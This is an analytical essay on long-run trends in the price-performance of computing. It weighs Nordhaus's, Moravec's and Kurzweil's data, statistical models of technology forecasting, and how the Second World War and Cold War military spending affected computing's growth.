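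Nordhaus has the better case on this point, though not a conclusive one. He began with Moravec's data, found them poorly documented and in places inaccurate, and set out to check them against original sources. AI Impacts describes another series, drawn largely from Moravec's data, in which price-performance improved only about 250-fold in the 48 years before the 1940s, and calls growth in that period "ambiguous and small".

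The two men also count costs differently. Moravec charts the computing power of $1,000 worth of machine, while Nordhaus adds operating costs, which for a hand-operated calculator were presumably mostly the clerk's time. In the 2002 draft, the machine accounts for 18 percent of the cost of computing on a Burroughs calculator of 1905 but 96 percent on ENIAC. A faster calculator saves little if most of the cost is the clerk, and rising wages can cancel the saving. Between the Burroughs and the Marchant of 1935, the capital cost of a given amount of computing power hardly changed, but the total cost rose two and a half times. The break in the 1940s is therefore smaller when measured by the cost of the machine alone than when the clerk's wages are included.

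Moravec's figures show the doubling time halving in the 1940s, from four years to two, and Nordhaus's show sustained growth beginning then. Kurzweil's 2001 essay also describes an acceleration, with the doubling time falling from three years to two around 1950. These accounts are not independent, because Gray lists Moravec among his sources, and Kurzweil and Nordhaus used Moravec's data too.

### The slowdown that Nordhaus could not explain

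Between 1945 and 1985, the growth rate fell in every decade that Nordhaus measured. This is hard to reconcile with Kurzweil's double exponential growth, in which the rate should have risen throughout. The early declines are within the margin of error, but the drop to 21.6 percent after 1975 is large. If costs had kept falling at the previous decade's rate, computing in 1985 would have cost less than a quarter of what it did, a difference equal to four years of progress at that earlier rate.

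The date of the slowdown depends on the method. Nordhaus's 2002 regression allowed the growth rate to change in 1940, 1950 and so on. It estimated that price-performance grew by about 30 percent a year (in ordinary terms) in both the 1960s and the 1970s, after 59 percent in the 1950s. He called the change in 1960 statistically significant, although at 1.9 times its standard error it falls just short of the usual threshold. When he compared representative machines instead, growth was fast in the 1960s, at 56 percent a year, and slow only in the 1970s. The 2007 regression allowed the rate to change in the middle of each decade instead, and showed only one very slow period, from 1975 to 1985.

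Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom also found a slowdown, which AI Impacts dates to the 1970s and 1980s. They used John McCallum's data collection, which doesn't appear to draw directly on Moravec's data. But Nordhaus also used McCallum's collection, so their finding is only partly independent of his. A real slowdown sometime between 1960 and 1985 seems likely because it appears under several methods, but its start and end dates are uncertain by a decade.

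Nordhaus left both the timing and the cause open. One possible clue is that, from the 1970s to the 1980s, small personal computers were joining his sample, which had consisted largely of much bigger machines. Over that period, the median machine only doubled in speed and its memory halved, but computing on it became more than 12 times cheaper. The arrival of small machines helps explain why speed grew so little. It is a less convincing explanation for the slower fall in costs, because cheap small machines should have made costs fall faster.

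After 1985, improvement accelerated to 74.3 percent a year. By about 1989 costs had fallen to where they would have been if the 1965 to 1975 rate had continued, and they then fell well below that path. The slow decade was therefore a temporary deviation from the earlier trend, though it lasted longer than either world war.

### What the break means for claims about the world wars

Kurzweil said that neither world war affected the growth of computing. Nordhaus's figures cannot test this claim for the First World War, because they show so little growth to interrupt. At 0.6 percent a year, a four-year stop would have lowered price-performance by 2.4 percent, far too little to detect when estimates differ by a factor of three. Even at Moravec's faster pre-war pace, the loss would have been only a factor of two. The same problem applies to the Great Depression. Without evidence of much growth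 in this period, nobody can say that it continued smoothly through either event.

The Second World War is a different case, because the growth rate rose sharply at about that time. A LessWrong post, *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price*, describes "a continuous and consistent trend from 1900 through 2023". "Continuous" is defensible because computing kept getting cheaper over the long run, but the trend was not consistent if the yearly rate rose from under 1 percent to 45 percent within a few years of 1944.

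The timing of the break does not prove that the war caused it. The acceleration of 1985 was slightly larger in percentage points and happened in peacetime. Faster growth after 1944 also does not rule out losses during the war. Nordhaus's 2002 list has nine machines from 1939 to 1945, all of them special projects such as Colossus and the Harvard Mark I. The last ordinary office calculator before them dates from 1935, and the next commercial machine, the IBM 604, from 1948. The record does not show what a business could buy for its money in 1943, so ordinary buyers could have suffered a wartime setback while military and research machines improved rapidly.

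Jurvetson's more cautious claim, that wars make no meaningful difference to the long-term trajectory, is harder to defend against this evidence than against the long chart. Small wartime losses are consistent with it, but a lasting change in the growth rate is a change in the long-term trajectory. On Nordhaus's rates, a forecaster in 1939 who extended the existing trend to 1955 would have expected a dollar to buy about 10 percent more computing, but it bought more than 90 times as much. Jurvetson can still argue that electronic computing would have arrived at about the same time without a war, but he cannot use the pre-war trend as evidence that nothing changed.

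## The view that computing follows a noisy trend in which shocks can last

Nordhaus's margins of error hold only if chance gains and losses in computing soon fade. Statisticians have studied whether computing ever grew at a constant rate and whether a technology that falls behind its trend catches up.

### Six long records that a constant rate does not fit

Jurvetson argued in *transcending moores law* (2009) that a general capability such as computation, storage or bandwidth "tends to follow a pure exponential". In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested these three capabilities using six series. The series cover storage per unit of volume, bandwidth and calculations per second, each with and without cost taken into account. Five of the six go back to the nineteenth century. The storage data run from punch cards to optical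 discs, and the calculation data from mechanical calculators to supercomputers.

All six are record series. Nagy and colleagues chose this form because the data have many gaps, and a record series requires data on only the best machines.

Koh and Magee, who collected the data, had fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each series. That method assumes that the trend really is straight and that each deviation from it is independent of the last, and neither assumption held. Nagy and colleagues therefore allowed the trend to curve and let deviations linger, although in their model a deviation still fades with time. They compared four curves, in which y is performance, t is the year and the other letters are constants:

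- constant exponential: ln y = a + bt
- power function: ln y = (1/λ) × ln(1 + λ(a + bt))
- two joined exponentials: ln y = a + bt, plus c(t − s) after year s
- double exponential, as Kurzweil proposed: ln y = a + e^(b + ct)

In the power function, λ sets how the growth rate changes. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes a constant exponential. When λ is negative, the doubling time shrinks by the same amount every year, so growth is faster than exponential. Nagy and colleagues found that λ was negative and statistically significant in all six series, so they rejected a constant exponential for each.

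A power function with a negative λ reaches infinity in a particular year. No machine can be infinitely fast, so growth would have to stop following the curve before then. The estimates of that year were too uncertain to be useful.

Two joined exponentials also fitted significantly better than one in all six series. This second test is probably too lenient, because searching many possible break years raises the odds of a good fit by luck. The power function result does not have this problem.

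### Why the data could not choose between a curve and a break

A more flexible curve nearly always fits better, so Nagy and colleagues compared the four using the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra constants. The two joined exponentials scored better than the power function on five series, and the double exponential scored worse than the power function on four. The differences were too small to rank the curves. The four curves are close together over the years with data and diverge widely only when extended into the future.

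If growth accelerated smoothly, no war or other event is needed to explain why it was faster in 1950 than in 1930, but if two exponentials meet at a corner, something changed at about the date where they meet. Rejecting a constant rate therefore counts against Kurzweil's recent description of the trend as a straight line, but it does not confirm Nordhaus's break in 1944. Neither curve allows for the slow growth that Nordhaus found between 1975 and 1985, since both rule out a slowdown after an acceleration.

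Nagy and colleagues also quote a warning that Jurvetson gave them in 2009: "one can tell any choice of stories from the selection of segments". Someone who already knows how a series turned out can place the breaks between segments to support the account they prefer. Gray, for example, divided the history of computing into three periods of growth, two of which overlap between 1955 and 1960. To avoid this bias, Nagy and colleagues estimated the year of the break as part of the fit.

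That removes the choice of date, but researchers must still choose how many segments to allow. Nagy and colleagues raised this objection themselves, arguing that if a series can have two trends, it could also have a third. They therefore expected the joined exponentials to forecast poorly. Unlike Nordhaus, they chose not to interpret the breaks as technological revolutions. Jurvetson's warning also applies to his own chart, because drawing one line through the whole record is a choice about how many segments to use.

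The paper's appendix gives a reason why growth might accelerate. Suppose an innovation is complete only when engineers have met the last of many independent requirements. For most ways the waiting times might vary, the completion date then follows one of three standard distributions. Under the paper's assumptions about cost, these produce growth that is slower than exponential, exactly exponential, or faster than exponential. Constant exponential growth is the borderline case, so if the theory is right, there is no reason to expect it by default. The theory is speculative, and the paper does not test it separately.

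### A fixed line or a random walk

What happens after a technology departs from its trend is the subject of Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*. They compared two models of cost. Here y is the natural logarithm of cost, and μ, the drift, is its average yearly change, which is negative when a technology gets cheaper:

- fixed line: y in year t = y₀ + μt + e_t
- random walk with drift: y in year t = y in year t−1 + μ + n_t

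Both e_t and n_t are chance shocks that average zero. In the fixed-line model, this year's cost depends only on the line and this year's shock. In the random walk, each year starts from wherever the last one ended. Adding up the yearly steps gives:

- y in year t = y₀ + μt + (n₁ + n₂ + … + n_t)

Suppose a technology's cost normally halves every year, and a shortage one year leaves it at twice the expected level. If the cost follows a fixed line, it falls by a factor of four the next year and returns to the line. If it follows a random walk, it halves as usual and stays twice as high as it would have been without the shortage. A shock is therefore a temporary deviation in the fixed-line model and a level shift in the random walk. Neither model allows for a trend break, because μ never changes.

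### The hindcasts on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond tested how well past trends would have predicted later costs by running hindcasts, which are forecasts made from a past date using only data up to that date. They collected data on 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had fallen by a statistically significant amount. Most of the 53 are industrial chemicals, but the set also includes transistors, memory chips, hard disks, American milk and Japanese beer.

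For each forecast, they used six years of data, which contain five yearly changes. They took the average of those changes as the drift and projected it up to 20 years ahead from the latest cost. They repeated this from every possible starting year and produced 6,391 forecasts.

The random-walk model also predicts how large the errors should be. A forecast can go wrong because new shocks arrive or because the estimated drift is off. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly shocks, τ of them together have a variance of τK². A drift estimated from m yearly changes has a variance of K²/m, and extending it over τ years multiplies that by τ². Adding the two gives the formula for independent shocks:

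- expected squared error = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

If K is also an estimate, Farmer and Lafond multiply the result by (m − 1)/(m − 3). This factor doubles the squared error when m is 5 but adds only 6 percent when m is 37.

The actual errors grew with the length of the forecast roughly as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Farmer and Lafond therefore let part of each shock carry over into the following year:

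- yearly change in y = μ + v_t + θv_{t−1}

A θ of 0.63 means that 63 percent of a shock repeats a year later, so that in the end it moves the level by 1.63 times its original size. The expected squared error becomes:

- K² × A ÷ (1 + θ²), where A = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)

With θ at 0.63, the predicted errors matched the observed ones at nearly every horizon up to 20 years. Farmer and Lafond chose 0.63 because it gave this match, so the agreement is less impressive than if they had fixed the value in advance. When they estimated θ separately for each technology, the average was only about 0.25, which their test of the error distribution rejected. The higher value may therefore be compensating for other faults in the model. Progress also appeared slightly slower than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

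The choice of technologies makes the results look somewhat better than a real forecaster could expect. Farmer and Lafond used the full record to decide which technologies were improving, which excluded nuclear power because its costs rose. In Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply to Evolution of Technologies Beyond Transistors*, Nordhaus made a related objection to an earlier study of 62 technologies, that technologies that fail in the market never enter the data. If a war or slump drove a technology off the market, the test would omit the worst shock in that technology's history.

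### The case for lasting shocks

Farmer and Lafond prefer the random walk mainly because it forecasts better on average, especially a few years ahead. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest cost, while a fixed-line forecast starts from the trend line, as if any gap between the line and the latest cost would close at once.

The correlation between yearly changes also counts against the fixed line. If costs returned to the line after every shock, an unusually good year would tend to follow a bad one, and θ in the formula for correlated shocks would be exactly −1. Of the 45 technologies with usable estimates, 35 had a positive θ. Farmer and Lafond set aside another eight, with estimates close to plus or minus one, as probable failures of the method. Five of those were at −1, as a fixed line would imply, but none of the five had more than 18 years of data.

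This is evidence against shocks that vanish within a year, but much weaker evidence against shocks that fade over ten or twenty years, as deviations could in the model Nagy and colleagues used. Statisticians would normally settle the matter with a unit-root test, in which they assume that shocks are permanent and look for evidence that the shocks fade. Most of the 53 series were too short for such a test to work, often with only 15 or 20 observations.

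Longer series might not help if the trend has a break. *Unit Root Testing with Slowly Varying Trends* (2020) simulated series in which a tenth of each deviation disappeared every period, so shocks always faded. With 100 observations and a sharp break in the trend, a standard unit-root test detected the fading in at most 17 percent of runs, and in 0.1 percent when the break was largest. A yearly record of computing since 1939 has fewer than 100 observations. If the record starts early enough to include the break of the 1940s, a test could make shocks look permanent because the trend changed.

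Lafond, Bailey and colleagues faced the same choice in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), which tests Wright's law on 51 products. Under this law, a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Several checks favoured a version in which shocks accumulate, rather than one in which costs return to a fixed relationship with production. Lafond and colleagues did not treat these checks as rigorous, again because the series were short. Their data also closely resemble those of Farmer and Lafond, so the result is not independent confirmation.

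If production grows at a steady exponential rate, Wright's law and a simple exponential trend give the same forecasts. They differ when production stops. Under Wright's law, learning then stops too, and later costs stay above their old path until extra production makes up for the lost experience.

### A ten-year forecast for transistors

The transistor series is one of the longest in the set, with 38 years of costs and so 37 yearly changes. Farmer and Lafond estimate that the logarithm of cost has a drift of −0.50 a year, with yearly noise of 0.24. That drift is equivalent to a 39 percent fall in cost each year. Over ten years the logarithm falls by 5, so the median forecast is that cost falls by a factor of e⁵, or about 148.

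If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is 0.24² × (10 + 100/37), or 0.73. Its square root, 0.86, is the standard error of the logarithm, which corresponds to a factor of 2.35 in cost. Dividing and multiplying 148 by 2.35 gives a range of 63 to 350. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from future shocks, and the rest from uncertainty about the drift.

The range depends heavily on how shocks are assumed to behave. The table leaves out the small correction for estimating K. The first row uses the usual regression formula for a fixed line with the same yearly scatter.

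| Assumption about shocks | Fall in cost over ten years, one standard error either side |
|---|---|
| Vanish within a year (fixed line) | 123 to 179 times |
| Last and are independent | 63 to 350 times |
| Last, with the correlation estimated for transistors (θ = 0.19) | 55 to 400 times |
| Last, with the correlation that matches all 53 technologies (θ = 0.63) | 47 to 470 times |

A 95 percent interval under the last assumption runs from about 15 to 1,500. Even the lower end is a large improvement, so the trend is clearly useful for forecasting. But a forecaster who treats the trend as a fixed line will be far too confident about the size of the improvement.

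### How a smooth chart can contain lasting losses

A random walk with drift can look almost straight on a logarithmic chart. The total drift grows in proportion to time, but the combined effect of the shocks typically grows only with the square root of time, because good and bad years partly cancel. At the transistor rates, 80 years of drift lower the logarithm of cost by 40, while 80 years of independent shocks typically move it by about 2.1. The shocks would shift the end of the line by only 5 percent of the chart's height, even though they never fade. So the straightness of Kurzweil's chart is no evidence that computing recovered from its setbacks.

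Even with perfect measurements, a two-year wartime loss would be hard to distinguish from chance. A typical yearly shock of 0.24 equals about half a year of progress. If shocks follow a normal distribution, about one year in 54 would bring no progress, even without a war or pandemic. Over ten years, independent shocks typically leave a technology a year and a half ahead of or behind its expected path, and correlated shocks leave it about two years ahead or behind.

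Transistors have improved more steadily than most technologies that improve as fast. Across the 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement came with larger yearly noise. On their fitted line, a technology with the transistor's drift would have noise of about 0.40.

Past interruptions also lower the measured drift. If the transistor record included a complete two-year stop, its measured average of 0.50 a year would have been 0.53 without the stop. A forecast based on the measured rate therefore allows for interruptions as frequent and severe as those in the record, but not for worse ones. After a new shock, a forecaster who accepts the random walk should start from the current level and not expect the loss to reverse.

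### Changes of pace

The random walk does less well when the growth rate changes, and Nordhaus found that it changed in 1985. A forecaster who extended the rate of the preceding decade would have expected costs to fall by a factor of nine over the next ten years, but they fell by a factor of nearly 1,700. With ten years of data, and assuming the same yearly noise as for transistors, the forecast misses by 3.7 standard errors even after the correction for correlated shocks. The noise in computing costs would have to be 0.44 a year, almost twice the transistor figure, for the miss to be within two standard errors.

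Farmer and Lafond accept that some of their 53 series contain breaks, but argue that these are too small and too rare to make forecasting useless. Their hindcasts support this argument for horizons of up to 20 years. The forecasts also became more accurate when they used more past data, up to 16 yearly changes, as one would expect if drifts were stable. For computers, however, Farmer and Lafond cite Nordhaus and the 2011 study by Nagy and colleagues and suggest that a constant exponential may be a reasonable approximation only over 50 years or less.

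Others who cite the work can easily miss that limit. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) cites both Farmer and Lafond and Nordhaus as evidence that individual technologies improve at constant yearly rates over the long term. Nordhaus's decade-by-decade rates suggest that the rate was not constant, at least for computing as a whole.

### Tests and extensions since 2015

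No single forecasting method is generally accepted. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 25 studies that extrapolated technology trends and noted that the best choice still depends on the data, the field and the user. But the error formula is still used. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) applied it to solar and wind power and reported that later costs have typically stayed within the method's 95 percent intervals. This assessment comes from one of the method's inventors, and costs are more likely to stay within wide intervals than narrow ones.

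Individual components may improve even less regularly than yearly cost figures suggest. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million product records from two electronics distributors. For 29 capabilities, such as the clock speed of memory chips, they tracked the level that only the best 1 percent of products reached and counted any rise of more than about 26 percent as an advance. Most runs of consecutive advances (77.8 percent) lasted a single year. In three-year periods that began with an advance, the first year accounted for an average of 79.3 percent of the total gain, although selecting periods that start with a large gain tends to produce this pattern. A flat year or two in one component is therefore weak evidence that an outside event interrupted its progress.

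M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to predict advances in 204 capabilities. Adding 20 measures of the products on sale, their makers and the competition between them did not improve on forecasts based only on each capability's history. This suggests that a simple extrapolation is hard to improve on, even when its errors are large.

The renewable-energy study also contains a case in which shocks fade. Baumgärtner and Farmer examined the cost of building solar and wind farms in different countries, excluding the panels and turbines. Countries with unusually high or low costs moved back towards the world average, and about two-thirds of a deviation disappeared in five to seven years, although the coefficient they print for wind implies a faster return, of about three years. They suggest that countries learn from one another.

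If that explanation is right, how long a shock lasts depends partly on how many countries it affects. A country set back by war can copy methods that others kept improving, so it may catch up with them within a decade. When a shock slows every leading producer at once, none of them has newer methods for the others to copy, and the world may never regain the lost time.

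## Did the Second World War and the Cold War interrupt computing or drive it?

The Second World War set back some computer builders but not others. Air raids destroyed machines in Berlin, while a team in Philadelphia, out of bombers' reach, built ENIAC for the US Army. In a talk recorded in 2023, *Ray Kurzweil Q&A* (2024), Kurzweil repeated that growth in computing "has never stopped", not even for that war. But the stories he told to illustrate his chart are about wartime governments whose decisions helped or hindered a machine. In his telling, Germany saw no military value in Zuse's computer, while Britain fully backed Colossus. (He also wrongly credited Colossus with winning the Battle of Britain, which ended three years before the machine first ran.) If such decisions mattered, a smooth world total could hide large gains and losses that cancelled each other out.

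### Four hypotheses

The war could have delayed computing, sped it up, moved it from one country to another, or had no effect on it. The historical record would look different in each case.

| What the war did | Best machines in the world | Machines in individual countries |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed computing | Fall behind the path they were on | Most countries fall behind |
| Made no difference | Stay on the path | Each country keeps its own pace |
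| Sped computing up | Move ahead of the path | Some countries gain more than others lose |
| Moved it between countries | Stay close to the path | Some countries gain what others lose |

A war might both drive and interrupt computing, for example by speeding up military computing while delaying office computing. The sharp upturn around 1944 suggests that the war sped up computing, but vacuum tubes were already common in radios, and someone might have built computers from them at about the same date in peacetime. The histories of individual machines are therefore better evidence.

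### The wartime machines

| Machine | First ran | Who paid | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z3, Berlin | 1941 | Zuse, with help from a German aeronautical institute | An air raid destroyed it in 1943 |
| Atanasoff-Berry Computer, Iowa | 1942 | A state college and a private foundation | Its builders abandoned it for war work |
| Colossus, Bletchley Park | 1943 | The British government | Britain scrapped most of the ten machines and hid their existence until the 1970s |
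| Harvard Mark I, Massachusetts | 1944 | Mainly IBM | The Navy used it in the war, and it ran until 1959 |
| ENIAC, Philadelphia | 1945 | The US Army | It ran until 1955 |

Zuse's work in Germany is the clearest case of the war delaying computing. The army called him up in 1939, then released him for aircraft work. His colleague Helmut Schreyer proposed a computer with about 2,000 vacuum tubes, but the authorities would not pay for it. After losing the Z3, Zuse took its successor, the Z4, out of Berlin in early 1945 and ended up in an Alpine village. The Z4 did not return to regular use until 1950, when the technical university in Zurich rented it.

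The Harvard Mark I fits the idea that war made little difference. Howard Aiken, a Harvard physicist, proposed it in 1937, and IBM agreed to build it in 1939, more than two years before the United States entered the war.

ENIAC, by contrast, was a product of the war. According to Nextgov's *Funding the future* (2026), the Army backed the untested design in 1943 because it needed artillery firing tables faster than people could calculate them. The machine had about 18,000 vacuum tubes. It did not start work until late 1945, a few weeks after the war ended, and its first job was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of US government support for computing. The designers of the first atomic bombs had made do with desk calculators and punched cards.

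The historian Matthew Hersch overstated the case when he told Nextgov that without American government support "the digital electronic computer would not exist". Britain had Colossus running two years before ENIAC, and John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry built an electronic calculating machine in Iowa with no military money. Neither was a general-purpose computer, but they show that several people had seen what vacuum tubes could do. Hersch's claim is easier to defend if he means that nobody else in 1943 would have paid for a machine of ENIAC's size.

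### What the war cost

Atanasoff and Berry both left for defence work in 1942, and nobody in Iowa carried on with their machine. The war also interrupted work on the transistor. Slomovic (1988), in *Anteing Up*, a RAND study of government and microelectronics, reports that William Shockley of Bell Labs built a solid-state amplifier in 1939, but it didn't work. Shockley spent much of the war on military research, and Bell Labs didn't produce a working transistor until 1947. But wartime radar research taught engineers how to make purer semiconductors, so the war can't be blamed for the whole eight years.

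The war probably disrupted the supply of computing machines more for ordinary buyers than for the military. IBM used part of its capacity to make rifles, and Burroughs made bombsights. That may partly explain why Nordhaus's list has no commercial machines between 1935 and 1948.

Secrecy also wasted some of the wartime work on computing. The British engineers who built Colossus could not publish the design or sell machines based on it. By contrast, ENIAC's designers lectured on their work in Philadelphia in 1946. Maurice Wilkes of Cambridge attended and then built EDSAC, which ran in 1949 and stored its data in mercury delay lines, a technology that engineers had developed for radar. Some people from Bletchley Park still took their experience to computer projects in Manchester and London.

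The individual histories suggest that the war increased the world's total computing, despite heavy losses in Germany and in civilian computing. Nobody knows by how much. If the war brought machines like ENIAC forward by five years, then at the growth rate of the following decade, a dollar in 1955 bought nearly ten times as much computing as it would otherwise have done. A one-year advance gives a factor of 1.6. Either would be an upward level shift. The decades of fast growth that followed also required continued engineering improvements and funding.

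### What wartime research money did to American invention

*America, Jump-Started* (Gross and Sampat, 2023) has the best statistical evidence on whether wartime research had lasting effects. It studies the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD), which ran most of America's civilian-led war research. Between 1940 and 1945, the OSRD signed more than 2,200 contracts, worth over $9 billion in 2022 dollars. At the height of the war, the US government funded the research behind nearly one in eight American patents, more than five times the prewar share.

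They divided the country into clusters, each consisting of one technology area in one county. For every cluster they calculated the share of patents filed between 1941 and 1948 that came from OSRD research, and they asked whether clusters with a larger share later produced more patents. Their main regression covers 1930 to 1970:

- ln(patents) = β × ln(OSRD share) + a constant for the cluster + a constant for the year

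The coefficient β has a separate value for each year. If it is close to zero before the war and positive afterwards, the clusters that received more OSRD research started to grow faster only once the money arrived.

Gross and Sampat found that patenting moved in parallel across clusters until 1940. It then surged in the heavily funded ones, fell briefly when the war ended, and rose sharply again. Doubling a cluster's OSRD share was associated with 20 percent more patents by 1960 and 30 percent more by 1970. In a separate comparison, the most heavily funded clusters were producing 40 to 50 percent more patents a year by 1970 than clusters with no OSRD patents.

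Because the regression uses logarithms, the effect compounds with each doubling. In communications, OSRD research accounted for 45.5 percent of wartime patents in Middlesex County, Massachusetts, home of the main radar laboratory, and 6.8 percent in Essex County, New Jersey. Middlesex's share was 2.7 doublings higher, so if both counties had followed the average relationship, Middlesex would have grown about twice as much as Essex by 1970. Middlesex did far better than average. Its patents in communications and computing rose almost thirtyfold during the war, fell back to their pre-war level, and by 1965 were more than ten times that level.

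OSRD may have picked places and technologies that were about to take off anyway. Gross and Sampat reply that the agency chose projects for their use in winning the war, not their commercial promise, and that the parallel paths before 1940 show no sign of an approaching boom. Their reply is reasonable, but parallel paths can't rule out that radar and electronics were about to break through in 1940. They also found that later federal research money helped these clusters but that the clusters did not need it to grow, since private firms and new arrivals patented more there too.

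The results are weaker evidence about the world as a whole. If inventors moved from Ohio to Massachusetts, the Massachusetts cluster would grow and the Ohio one would shrink with no gain in total invention. Gross and Sampat acknowledge that their comparison of clusters cannot distinguish such moves from new invention. They therefore also compared countries, and found that American patenting in the technologies OSRD had funded rose sharply relative to foreign patenting after the war. But their foreign data come from Britain, which was heavily bombed, and France, which was occupied for four years. The gap could reflect faster invention in the United States, wartime damage to invention abroad, or both. Patents also don't measure price-performance, and ENIAC was an Army project outside OSRD.

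Their history of the agency contrasts the Second World War with the First, which disrupted universities and companies by pulling scientists out of their laboratories. In the Second, the government mostly sent contracts to universities and firms, although the large central laboratories still drew researchers from all over the country. A war's effect on research therefore depends partly on how governments organise that research, which is a reason to doubt that war has any single effect on computing.

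### SAGE and the money of the Cold War

Cold War tension sustained at least one important computer project that would probably have ended under peacetime budgets. In 1944 the US Navy asked the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a flight simulator. MIT's engineers turned it into Whirlwind, a general-purpose digital computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. Jay Forrester, who led the work, originally planned to spend $875,000 over two years. By 1949 Whirlwind was using nearly 65 percent of the mathematics research budget of its sponsor, the Office of Naval Research. The office then planned to cut Whirlwind's yearly funding from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951.

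However, the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the US Air Force wanted a way to track incoming bombers. The Air Force took over as Whirlwind's main sponsor because the computer could process radar data in real time. The National Research Council puts the final cost at $17.4 million, about 20 times Forrester's first estimate.

The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), an air-defence system, grew out of Whirlwind. The Air Force opened the first of its 23 control centres in 1958 and the last in 1963, at a total cost of $8 billion to $12 billion. By then the main threat was from missiles, which SAGE could not stop, but the project had done a great deal for the computer industry. IBM built 56 computers for SAGE and earned over $500 million. Whirlwind's magnetic-core memory, which stored data in tiny magnetised rings, replaced every other kind of computer memory within five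 years and remained dominant until 1973. The company that wrote SAGE's software had trained more than 10,000 people by 1963, and 6,000 of them had moved on to other employers.

Before 1960, the government paid for about three-quarters of American computing, according to the National Research Council. It spent only $15 million to $20 million a year in 1950, but it funded many projects that private companies would not have paid for. The government's nuclear weapons laboratories also promised to buy fast computers before anyone had built them. IBM developed its first commercial electronic computer, the 701, known as the Defense Calculator, partly on the assurance that two of these laboratories would each take one.

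The computer industry grew out of the office-machine business as well as military funding. *Computing the American Way* traces IBM, Burroughs, Univac and NCR back to the boom in office machines in the late nineteenth century and calls that industry by far the most important forerunner of computing. These companies had factories, salesmen and business customers long before the Army wanted firing tables. The same work names only two companies founded in the 1950s that had achieved real success in computers by the end of the 1960s, Digital Equipment Corporation and Control Data Corporation, and both had military roots. Digital's founder, Kenneth Olsen, had worked on Whirlwind and said his company was based entirely on its technology. Control Data's founders came from a firm that the Navy's wartime code-breakers had set up. Without the Cold War, the older companies would probably still have sold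 computers eventually, but Digital and Control Data might never have existed.

### Who bought the first integrated circuits

The government's purchases of integrated circuits are the best-documented case of military demand supporting a new generation of hardware. The military played a smaller part in the invention of the transistor and the integrated circuit. Slomovic notes that Bell Labs developed the transistor for telephone networks, and that there is no evidence that military demand played a significant part. Jack Kilby of Texas Instruments built the first integrated circuit in 1958 without government funding, though he knew of the government's interest. The Army, Navy and Air Force each had a programme for shrinking electronics at the time, but all three had backed other designs.

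Private buyers were slow to follow. IBM, the largest private customer of every big semiconductor firm, decided against integrated circuits for its new System/360 computers. But in 1962 NASA chose integrated circuits for the computer that would guide the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon, and the Air Force soon chose them for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The table combines yearly sales of integrated circuits, from the website History of Computer Communications, with Slomovic's figures for all semiconductors, including individual transistors.

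| Year | Integrated circuits sold ($ million) | Bought by the US government ($ million) | Government share of integrated circuits | Government share of all semiconductors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | 4 | 4 | 100% | 39% |
| 1963 | 16 | 15 | 94% | 35% |
| 1964 | 41 | 35 | 85% | 28% |
| 1965 | 79 | 57 | 72% | 28% |
| 1966 | 148 | 78 | 53% | 27% |
| 1967 | 228 | 98 | 43% | 27% |
| 1968 | 312 | 115 | 37% | 25% |

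The government's share fell because other customers arrived, not because the government left. Its own purchases rose 29-fold in six years, while sales to everyone else went from nothing to $197 million. Across all semiconductors its share had peaked earlier, at 48 percent in 1960, and was down to 12 percent by 1977. (The two sets of figures don't check each other, since both go back to the same 1982 book.)

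Apollo usually gets more credit than its spending on integrated circuits warrants. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the Apollo computers used 200,000 circuits at $20 to $30 each and were the largest user of integrated circuits until Minuteman overtook them by 1965. That comes to $4 million to $6 million, about as much as the whole market in 1962 but only around 5 percent of what the government spent on the chips from 1962 to 1965. Most of the financial support must have come from other programmes, and Apollo may have mattered most as an early, demanding customer.

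Wright's law, under which costs fall as cumulative production grows, can be used to estimate roughly how much time government buying saved. Non-government customers had spent $99 million on integrated circuits by the end of 1966, but all customers together had passed that total about a year and a half earlier, in mid-1965. The same comparison a year or two later gives a similar gap. If the government had bought nothing and civilian customers had bought the same amount, the industry would have reached each level of cumulative production about a year and a half later.

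I would treat this as a low estimate. Civilian customers started buying chips as prices fell, and prices fell partly because the government had already bought so many. Without a buyer willing to pay $20 to $30 per chip, the civilian market might have started years later. But IBM and others were already buying large numbers of transistors and had good reason to want them smaller and cheaper, so I think a delay of two to five years is more plausible than no integrated circuits at all.

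### Whether growth depended on the military

If military money had been the main cause of growth in computing, growth should have slowed as that money became less important, and for four decades it did. In *The Federal Partnership with U.S. Industry in U.S. Computer Research*, a summary of his own earlier history, the economist Kenneth Flamm estimates that the federal government paid for perhaps 60 percent of computer makers' research and development in the 1950s, about a third by the mid-1960s, 22 percent in 1975 and 13 percent in 1980. Over roughly the same period, the yearly improvement in price-performance that Nordhaus measured fell from 45 percent to 22 percent.

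The next decade doesn't fit the pattern. Between 1985 and 1995, price-performance improved by 74 percent a year, faster than in any other period Nordhaus measured, while the federally funded share of computer makers' research fell from about 15 percent to 0.6 percent. Some of the fall might be due to how research was classified, because official statistics assign each company's research to a single industry and IBM was moving from hardware into software and services. But the share was already down to 6 percent in 1990. By then, a huge commercial market could support very fast growth with hardly any direct government funding.

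Government money therefore seems to have mattered most when there was no other large customer. According to Flamm, business uses outweighed government ones by the mid-1960s, and the commercial market was driving the industry's technology by the mid-1970s, but the government remained the dominant customer for the fastest machines for longer. The Cold War was thus decisive for how much computing a dollar bought in the 1950s and nearly irrelevant to it by the 1980s, though it still strongly influenced the speed of the fastest machine.

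None of this fits the claim that events had no effect on computing. It does support a weaker version, that a technology depends on a few sponsors only until it matures.

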